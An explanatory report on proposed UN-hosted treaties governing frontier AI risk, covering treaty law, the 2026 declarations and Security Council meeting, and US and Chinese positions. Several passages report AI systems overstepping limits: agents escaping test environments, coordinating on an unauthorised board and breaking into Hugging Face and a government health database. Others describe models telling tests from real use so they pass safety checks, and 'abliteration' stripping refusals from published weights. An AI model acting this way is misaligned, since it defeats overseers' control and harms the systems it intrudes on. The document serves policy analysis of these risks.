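# UN-hosted treaties on frontier AI risk and how such treaties are enforced

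## What frontier AI risk and a UN-hosted treaty are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. General-purpose models can do many kinds of work, from writing software to explaining laboratory methods, unlike narrower systems that play chess or rank search results. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have proposed various international agreements on the dangers of these models. Such an agreement could be a treaty hosted by the United Nations (UN), meaning a binding agreement between states that is negotiated in a UN body or administered by a UN body or UN-linked organisation.

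### Frontier models and their risks

"Most capable at a given time" is too loose for a legal text, since the frontier moves every few months. Most drafters instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, because it can be measured. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals and found that oversight would begin anywhere from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ operations. The European Union's AI Act uses $10^{25}$, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set reporting duties at $10^{26}$. The highest of these figures is 100,000 times the lowest, so the choice of number largely decides whether a treaty covers a handful of companies or a large part of the industry. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers now also improve a model by letting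 it use more computing power while it works on an answer, which a training threshold does not count.

Advocates of international action worry most about loss of human control over AI and deliberate misuse, especially for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. It is hard to say how much difference that help would make, because an attacker would still need materials and a working laboratory. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. Criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the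 same tools, and nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders gain more.

Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. For this to happen, a system would have to be able to undermine oversight and tend to do so, and people would have to deploy it with enough access to do harm. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others dismiss the scenario, arguing that AI will never develop these capabilities or that monitoring would catch the behaviour in time.

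Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that existing systems could not escape all human control. That judgement predates the incidents of 2026, in which AI systems got round test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Breaking into a system is well short of escaping all control, but escape would depend on being able to do it, among other abilities. In July 2026 forty scientists and experts on a UN panel warned that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control (Rudaw, 2026). According to the United Nations (2026), the panel's view is that present safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in capabilities.

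Some governments rank the risks differently. Renata Dwan, a UN Foundation fellow, worked on the Global Digital Compact, a UN framework on digital cooperation. She told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries in the talks suspected "safety" was a way to keep a powerful technology from them, and wondered whether they were facing another nuclear non-proliferation regime.

### Why the risks cross borders, and why two countries dominate

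A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it almost everywhere, so the people it harms may live under a government with no authority over the developer. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, and nobody can recall the copies. Scholefield and colleagues collect the usual arguments for going beyond national rules: harm crosses borders, checking compliance takes several countries' help because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, and states that compete with each other may neglect safety. The argument from competition is probably the strongest, because a government that slows its own developers bears the whole burden but gains little safety if other countries' developers carry on. Bengio and colleagues note, however, that international coordination constrains sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with rules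 and can involve very long negotiations.

Few countries have frontier AI developers for a treaty to slow. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Industry made over 90% of that year's notable models, according to United Nations University. These counts probably understate the concentration at the frontier, because a model can also qualify as "notable" through citations or historical interest. Computing power is even more concentrated, with two countries holding roughly 90% of the compute behind the leading systems, according to UN panel findings reported in The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the technology is closing* (2026). A newcomer would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to build a leading system. Competition between the United States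 and China is sharper because their best models perform similarly. In March 2026, the best US model was ahead by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

A deal between the United States and China alone would therefore cover most frontier developers. The other 190 or so UN members still matter because they use the models and suffer the harm, some of them supply parts of the chip industry, and any of them could host a company that wanted to escape stricter rules. But a treaty that neither the United States nor China joined would fail to achieve most of its purpose.

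### The ladder from declaration to treaty

AI governance has so far mostly used instruments weaker than a treaty. In September 2026 leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission endorsed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, asked governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents, and asked UN members to explore a new international institution. The call is a political declaration, which governments endorse without taking on legal obligations. In 2025 the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, passed a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which produced the *Preliminary Report* (2026).

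| Instrument | Legal force | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | None | Nobody | The September 2026 call |
| General Assembly resolution | Recommendation to states; binding on internal UN matters such as the budget | UN bodies | Resolution 79/325 (2025), on the AI panel |
| Security Council resolution | Binding where the Council takes a decision, otherwise a recommendation | All UN members | Resolution 1540 (2004), on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups |
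| Framework convention | Binding, mostly general duties | Its parties | UN climate convention (1992) |
| Protocol | Binding, usually more specific duties | States that join the protocol | Kyoto Protocol (1997) |
| Full treaty | Binding, main duties in one text | Its parties | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) |

The Security Council is the only body discussed here that can bind a state against its will, under Article 25 of the UN Charter. China and the United States both hold a veto there, so each can block a decision aimed at its own companies.

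States can agree on aims early in a framework convention and negotiate numerical targets later in protocols. A state can also join the convention without joining its protocols. The United States ratified the climate convention in 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, so the protocol's emission targets never bound it.

Whether an agreement is binding depends on whether the states meant to take on legal obligations, not on its title. The United Nations Treaty Collection includes declarations, memoranda of understanding and exchanges of notes among the names of binding instruments.

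### What "UN-hosted" can mean

The UN's role may be limited to giving governments a place to negotiate. For example, governments negotiated the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons at a UN conference that ended in 1980, and added separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014.

Once a treaty exists, a UN secretariat may also serve it by preparing meetings and collecting the parties' reports. The UN Environment Programme does this for the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

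In the most elaborate arrangement, a separate organisation runs the system with its own member states, budget and inspectors, and a formal agreement ties it to the UN. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague does the equivalent work for chemicals. People who call for "an IAEA for AI" mean this kind of organisation, which costs far more than a secretariat that files reports. The arrangements overlap. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, came out of the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that the UN services, before its own organisation took over.

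### How a state joins, limits and leaves a treaty

The rules on consent come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has 119 parties according to the Swedish legal database lagen.nu. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it. Ratification matters less here because the convention largely codifies customary law, as LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* explains, and customary law binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

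Once negotiators have adopted a text, states sign it. Where the treaty requires ratification, the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes signature as expressing a state's willingness to continue the process. Signing also obliges the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to be bound only when it ratifies the treaty, often after its parliament has approved. A state that did not sign can usually accede later, which has the same legal effect as ratification, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

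Even then, the treaty binds nobody until it enters into force. The text normally sets the condition for this. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, took effect 180 days after the 65th ratification. Without such a clause, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention requires every negotiating state to consent to be bound first, so a single reluctant government could delay the treaty for the rest. A state that has consented to be bound by a treaty in force is a party to it. States that are not parties have no obligations under it unless they agree to them.

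A reservation is a statement by which a state joining a treaty excludes or modifies a provision for itself. For example, a state might join an agreement on reporting AI incidents but reserve the right not to report those involving military systems. The effect is mutual, so the other parties would not owe that state reports on their own military systems either. Under the default rules, a government that does not object within twelve months is treated as accepting the reservation. No reservation may contradict the treaty's object and purpose, and drafters can forbid reservations altogether, as they did for the articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

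A state withdraws from a treaty under the terms the treaty contains. For example, a party can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. If a treaty has no exit clause, a state generally cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In those cases, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

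Of these rules, the one on amendments may be the most awkward for AI. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it. Yet some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues want compute thresholds revised as often as every couple of months. Drafters would probably have to put the thresholds in an annex that a regular meeting of the parties could change.

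### States make the promise, companies do the work

Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek cannot become parties to a treaty of this kind. A treaty duty binds a company only when a government turns it into national law, with a regulator to apply it and a penalty for ignoring it. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires this step. Each party must use criminal law to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do.

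Either the state or the company can then break its obligations without the other doing so. If a government ratifies the treaty but legislates late or badly, the state is in breach, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention does not let a party use its internal law as an excuse. The company, however, has broken no rule. If the government passes a sound law and a company secretly ignores it, whether the state is in breach depends on how the treaty words the state's duty. A state that promised to require companies to report incidents has met its obligation, but a state that promised that the other parties would receive a report of every serious incident has not.

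That choice of wording matters a lot for frontier AI because companies hold most of the information. United Nations University points out that companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have not disclosed the training code, dataset size or training duration of several of the most resource-intensive systems. A government that cannot legally demand this information could sign a reporting treaty in good faith and still have very little to report.

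### Reporting, verification, breach and response

Discussions of treaty "enforcement" often treat four different activities as one. A narrow agreement, which covers only the reporting of serious AI incidents and does not regulate AI development itself, can again serve as an example.

- **Reporting** is a party's own account: the government tells the others that an incident took place.
- **Verification** means collecting and judging evidence on whether parties do what they promised. It might turn up an incident that nobody reported.
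- **A finding of breach** is a judgement, by someone with the authority to make it, that a party's conduct violated the treaty.
- **A response** is whatever the others then do, from a public rebuke to help with repairs, loss of rights or sanctions.

In the nuclear field, different bodies handle reporting, inspection, judging compliance and imposing sanctions. A state declares its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check the declaration. The agency's 35-member Board of Governors decides whether the state has failed to comply, and the Security Council decides whether to impose UN sanctions. Even if the inspectors do their job perfectly, their work need not lead to any action. Under many other treaties, parties submit reports that nobody checks.

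Checking that a government reported its AI test results honestly would not show that the results are accurate. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous model could pass a safety test and the government could truthfully report that result.

If a treaty has no provisions of its own on breach, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention applies. It covers material breaches, meaning an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The other parties may then suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach may suspend it towards the violator. The government invoking the breach must first notify the others and, except in special urgency, allow at least three months for objections. This remedy is reasonable for a trade agreement but ill-suited to a safety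 agreement, because if one party hides an incident, the others are no safer for withholding reports of their own. An AI treaty would need a response to breaches written into its own text, which Article 60 expressly allows.

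## What governments have agreed and refused on frontier AI

As of December 2026, there is no UN-hosted treaty on frontier AI. Governments have instead created a digital compact, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue, issued two political declarations, and held a Security Council meeting on the subject. The UN Secretary-General has asked them to begin talks on something larger. None of this obliges a state to do anything about its AI developers. (The Council of Europe, a regional organisation outside the UN, opened a binding AI convention for signature in 2024.) Treaty drafters can still learn from this record which ideas governments will endorse and how the wording changes once companies sign as well.

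### The compact, the panel and the dialogue

The General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact without a vote in September 2024, committing all 193 UN members to closer cooperation on AI (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The compact is the broadest of these instruments in membership, but also one of the vaguest. Its main promise on AI was to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue, both limited to civilian uses, and it contains no duty to test or license frontier models.

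The Assembly set up both bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government delegates. They assess existing research and publish a yearly report, which may inform policy but may not prescribe it. The panel can therefore warn that safeguards are falling behind, as it did in July 2026, but it cannot recommend a treaty or demand data from a company. Its members also write shorter briefs. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts one that described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents left their test environment in July 2026, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Delegates can now at least argue from a shared account of such events.

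The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political half of the arrangement. Its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to Stokel-Walker. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The turnout was an achievement for a new forum, but the delegates came to exchange views and had no mandate to negotiate rules.

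That could change at the next review. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that governments can only review them in 2027 or 2028, and could then let them start work on norms and principles. The compact's own review falls in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Any member can also put a resolution to the Assembly without waiting for a review, as the United States did with the first UN resolution on AI in 2024 and China did a few months later. But Oweke expects little material change from the UN in the short run, and he calls persuading Washington to give the organisation a larger role "an extremely uphill task".

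### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The Security Council discussed AI in 2023 and 2024. In September 2026, France held the Council's presidency and convened a meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on those risks. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. It was a ministerial briefing, in which invited speakers and Council members make statements.

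France first had to explain why AI was the Council's business, because the UN Charter makes the Council responsible for peace and security, not technology. French diplomats argued that AI makes dual-use expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* suggested that algorithms interacting with each other might one day trigger a war. The case became easier to argue on the day of the meeting, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

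Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, made the most extensive requests. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared mechanism for reporting them, and international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for licensing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Licensing goes much further than incident reporting because a developer needs an authority's permission before it proceeds.

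Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. He also wanted fast, accurate systems for classifying and reporting incidents, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn each other of new vulnerabilities. He told the Council that, as a principle, companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. It is unclear who would judge that evidence.

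Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was the most specific about treaties. According to Xinhua, he proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier capabilities for themselves. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) also lists international reporting of serious safety incidents among his requests.

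All three men wanted incident reporting and some shared way of testing models. They agreed less on other measures, and only Bengio asked for licensing.

The choice of speakers was open to criticism because three of the four best-known outsiders who briefed the Council ran AI companies, including Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Companies are also involved elsewhere in the UN system. The AI for Good Global Commission, launched in July 2026 by the UN's telecommunication agency, has founding members from Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that governments could not leave the protection of the public to technology companies. Oweke, by contrast, complained to Stokel-Walker that companies keep calling on governments to unite on AI safety but fail to take part in any meaningful way when the UN discusses it.

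These complaints are more compatible than they first appear. A chief executive who addresses the Council for a few minutes gains much public credit without taking on any duty to attend the slower meetings where officials need technical help. Altman conceded the point about legitimacy, saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to the Reuters report *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, carried by The Times of Israel. But the companies hold most of the information about frontier models, and the Council would have learned less about the systems it was discussing if it had refused to hear them.

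### The Finnish and Norwegian Call for Control

Two days before the Council met, the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The other signatories as of 21 September were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the European Commission. The call remained open for others to sign.

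The group was wider than the usual European one, but it included only two African governments, no Latin American government, and none of the five states with a veto in the Security Council. France and the United Kingdom later worked on the Paris Call, but in September the European Commission was the only institution backing the Finnish and Norwegian text that had real regulatory power over frontier developers, through the EU's AI Act.

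The most ambitious proposal in the Call is a new international institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. That last function has no obvious equivalent in the compact or the dialogue, which meet on a schedule rather than in response to events. But the President of Finland and his co-signatories asked UN members only to "explore" creating such a body, and they named no threshold, deadline or forum for negotiations. They also asked companies for "mandatory" testing before release, although only a legislature can make a test mandatory. A signatory could act consistently with the text without changing anything at home.

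### The Paris Call of 9 November

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which both governments and companies signed.

It is unclear who signed the Paris declaration, because the published lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, for a total of nine governments and nine companies. However, those nine governments are exactly France and the eight others that the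 French presidency named as attending, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so attendees may have been mistaken for signatories. Two weeks later, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

The Dutch and French versions of the text list transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification as urgent priorities, but the Canadian version leaves out verification. The difference may just be left over from an earlier draft. Such uncertainty would be unlikely with a treaty, because treaties have a depositary, which officially keeps the authentic text and the list of parties.

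The companies on both lists are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The French presidency presented the declaration as the first to combine company commitments in support of a coordinated international response. That description is generous, because companies had already made the Frontier Safety Commitments, which the Paris text cites, at the Seoul summit of 2024. Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI were among those companies, so on this count the Paris Call has a narrower base than the Seoul commitments.

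The signatories made three groups of commitments:

- **Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, drawing on the existing network of government AI institutes. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and keep them in a public repository.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and put in place mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise the need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
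- **Information sharing.** All sides will work on early warning and on a common classification of serious incidents. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The commitment on shutdown during training and internal use is probably the most valuable of these. Several of the incidents of 2026 happened during tests, before any public release, so a rule that applied only to products on sale would not have covered them. But the commitment covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes copies of published model weights. The developers only acknowledge that those copies are at risk of "abliteration", a technique for altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

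Elsewhere, qualifications weaken the commitments considerably. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with their existing practices, so a company that now lets outsiders test a model for a week before release could continue to do just that. The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this means little in a country whose authorities have set none. The Finnish and Norwegian Call asked UN members to explore a new institution, whereas the Paris signatories agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

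The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit based in Paris, objected that the Call is too weak. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits. Without them, each developer decides for itself which test result is bad enough to stop a release, and two companies could publish identical findings in the new repository and act on them in opposite ways. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French communiqué gave neither a timetable nor sanctions. In a press release for the Global Call for AI Red Lines, CeSIA (2025) had already argued that separate national efforts cannot manage a technology without borders and that only an international agreement can.

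Defenders of the Paris Call can reasonably answer that OpenAI and Anthropic would not have signed a text with penalties on a few weeks' notice, and that a public promise gives journalists and legislators something to hold the companies to. Evidence on how well such pressure works has to come from other regimes, as these promises are too recent for anyone to have tested them yet.

### The Bridgetown summit

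Barbados and the UN co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. At the end of the summit, Guterres called on member states to start discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply the rules.

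The following day he raised the idea in a Security Council debate on technology and conflict. He said states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In the same speech he repeated his earlier request for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

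A "framework" could mean anything from voluntary guidelines to a convention with protocols, and governments will argue about which form it should take before they argue about its content. No state took on an obligation by attending the summit, and Guterres leaves office soon, at the end of December 2026. The proposal now needs either a successor who will press for it or a group of governments willing to draft a resolution.

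### What the United States and China have said

The United States has given the clearest refusal. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council on 23 September that his government "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", as quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He was repeating what President Donald Trump, who prefers "superintelligence" as a name for AI in general, had told the General Assembly the day before. Kratsios also saw no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global structures, according to News' *US totally rejects any attempt to control superintelligence* (2026).

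Kratsios accepted international dialogue as long as it does not turn into global governance, and he favoured cooperation to share best practices. He also listed the US government's domestic measures, including work with frontier developers on testing new models, and clearinghouses that coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities. He objected to making the rules internationally, saying that the American people's representatives would legislate for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people.

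The United States is leaving established UN treaties, so it is unlikely to join a new one, especially on the industry it considers its greatest advantage. It left the World Health Organization in January 2026, and in the same month Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and agreements, including the UN climate convention. Trump told the General Assembly that whoever wins at AI wins altogether, and that the United States leads China "by a lot".

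The Trump administration will make commitments on AI to a rival, at least when they are few, specific and outside any UN body. Before Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping, the US ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, endorsed narrow guardrails with China on the spread of algorithms, on nuclear weapons systems and on keeping humans in the chain of command. He also warned against any "throttle" on American innovators (Yeni Şafak, *US envoy warns against AI 'throttle' amid China rivalry*). The two governments then agreed on a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents.

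China has been much more supportive of international rules. At the Council meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Xi told Trump the next day that both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. According to DW (2025), China had also backed the closing statement of the February 2025 Paris AI summit, which called for safe, open and inclusive AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai.

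It is harder to tell what China would accept in practice. It was not on the 21 September list of signatories to the Finnish and Norwegian Call, and it had not signed the Paris Call by 10 November. Both calls ask for independent evaluation of models. Beijing also risks little by supporting global rules in general while Washington is certain to refuse them. The real test would be a draft that gave foreign experts access to Chinese developers, but no government has yet proposed one.

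### Middle powers and the Global South

Middle powers, meaning states with some influence over AI but few or no frontier developers, have done most of the drafting. They have overlapping motives but prefer different instruments. Finland and Norway favour a new international institution. France wants an international framework and has built a coalition that includes companies. The United Kingdom declined the February 2025 statement but later joined the Paris meeting, and it plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 is an attractive forum because it includes both the United States and China, but it leaves out most of the world. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment while stressing that states could supervise models in different ways, according to Libnanews. Her position would fit a treaty on comparing test results better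 than one that required every state to supervise models in the same way.

Interest elsewhere has grown quickly. By the UN's count, AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 general debate, whereas five delegations raised it four years earlier. The Center on International Cooperation notes that the 2026 speeches dealt with equitable access as well as control and accountability.

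Many developing countries put access to AI first. Their objection is roughly that the countries that already have AI now worry about its dangers and propose rules that would slow its spread or make it more expensive, while people in poorer countries still lack the computing power, the skills and often the electricity to use it. They add that safety talks could take diplomatic attention and money away from development. Renata Dwan heard much the same suspicion during the talks on the compact. Brad Smith is the president of Microsoft, which would profit if AI spread faster in the global South. He said in Bridgetown that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety but that its spread in the global South needed to speed up.

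The Finnish and Norwegian Call acknowledges the objection, asking for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. But neither declaration commits anyone to provide funding.

There is also evidence that safety and access conflict less than the objection implies. According to allAfrica, a November brief by the UN panel found that AI models perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. A developer that tests its safeguards mostly in English could miss these failures, which would affect the users who already have the least access to good models. Funding local testing would therefore help with both safety and access.

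Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed when asked in an interview in Bridgetown that a frontier company should pay for the damage if one of its agents broke into a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to shut off the country's use of that company's models in an emergency. She wanted this "kill switch" to be a condition of sale. The Paris signatories promised shutdown mechanisms that the developers would operate, whereas Mottley's version would give the decision to the customer's government. Barbados is a small customer, and would need many others to insist on the same terms. Macron similarly argued at the summit that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call.

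### Which proposals have the widest support

| Proposal | United States | China | Other governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments notify each other of serious AI incidents | Accepts, in a bilateral channel | Accepts, in a bilateral channel | Both declarations call for sharing of incident information |
| International discussion without rules | Accepts | Accepts | Accept |
| Multilateral framework for AI risk | Rejects global governance | Supports stronger rules in general terms | Guterres, France and others ask for one |
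| Common evaluation framework with independent testers | Tests models at home; has not signed | Has not signed | Signatories of the Paris Call |
| International institution with a role in verification | Rejects | Has proposed a cooperation body of its own | Signatories of the Call for Control would explore one |
| International licensing, shared risk limits or a pause | Rejects | Has not endorsed them | Neither declaration includes them |

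The two leading AI powers agree on little, and most of what they agree on concerns exchanging information. They have agreed to report incidents only to each other. For a UN-hosted reporting treaty, both would have to agree to extend this private exchange to some 190 other states.

The table's entries for China are less certain than those for the United States. Kratsios stated what the US government refuses, but China's position on independent testers and licensing has to be inferred mainly from declarations it did not sign. A government may also decline to sign because it dislikes the hosts or because nobody consulted it on the draft.

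Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons does not fit easily into any row. He may well be right that all countries could support it, because the United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any means. For the same reason, a bare ban would add little law. A treaty would add more if it required governments to make AI developers test for this ability and guard against its misuse. Washington has given some sign that it would discuss the subject at the UN. In his General Assembly speech of September 2025, Trump proposed an AI system for verifying compliance with the convention and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. But he was proposing to use AI to police weapons, and a treaty that policed AI developers would meet the objections Kratsios raised a year later.

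## How UN treaties are adopted and blocked

An AI treaty, such as Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, needs a forum where states can agree on its text. The forum's decision rule limits what that text can contain. One government can block a treaty if the forum decides by consensus, but if states vote, a reluctant government can only decline to join, as the United States probably would with any broad treaty on frontier AI.

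### Consensus, votes and talks outside the UN

Consensus means that a decision passes if nobody formally objects. A government that dislikes a text can stay silent, so consensus requires less than unanimous support, but it still gives every participant a veto. The Conference on Disarmament, with 65 member states, needs consensus even to set its programme of work, and it has not agreed on a treaty since the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. Reviews of existing treaties can also fail for lack of consensus, as the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did in May (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026).

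The General Assembly can decide by vote, with a two-thirds majority needed on important questions and a simple majority on others. A separate treaty conference can also adopt a text by vote, and Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default threshold at two-thirds of the states present and voting. States that insist on consensus therefore do so by choice, usually because they want powerful countries to join the treaty afterwards.

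A majority in the UN General Assembly can sometimes adopt a treaty that has been blocked elsewhere. In 1996 India stopped the Conference on Disarmament from adopting the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Australia took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within weeks by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them, including India, can still keep it from taking effect. India, China and the United States are among those that have not ratified it.

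Willing states can also negotiate a treaty outside the UN's forums. Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines in October 1996, after the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had agreed only to restrict them. The participating governments finished in under a year and deposited the treaty with the UN Secretary-General. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, which produced a ban in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

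| Treaty | Route | Mandate to adoption | Adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | UN Environment Programme | About 4 years | 3.5 years |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Protocol to the Vienna Convention | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |
| Mine Ban Convention (1997) | Willing states, outside UN forums | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty (2017) | UN conference, by vote | 0.5 years | 3.5 years |
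| UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) | General Assembly committee, with a vote as fallback | 5 years | Not in force by the end of 2025 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement (2025) | World Health Assembly | 3.5 years | Cannot open for signature before its annex is adopted |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Regional organisation | About 2 years | Not in force by the end of 2025 |

The main holders of the weapons stayed out of the two quickest negotiations. The figures also understate how long every route takes, because they leave out the years of argument before anyone issued a mandate. The argument over autonomous weapons is still at that stage.

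### The autonomous weapons talks

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that the UN debate on these weapons began in 2013 with a report to the Human Rights Council by Christof Heyns, an independent expert on unlawful killings. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up the subject the following year. The convention was a natural choice of forum because the main military powers belong to it, but its 128 parties decide by consensus.

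In December 2021, after eight years of discussion, a majority of countries at the convention's review conference wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking this, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The conference agreed only to hold ten days of talks in 2022 to consider "possible measures". The United States had proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, but few countries supported the proposal.

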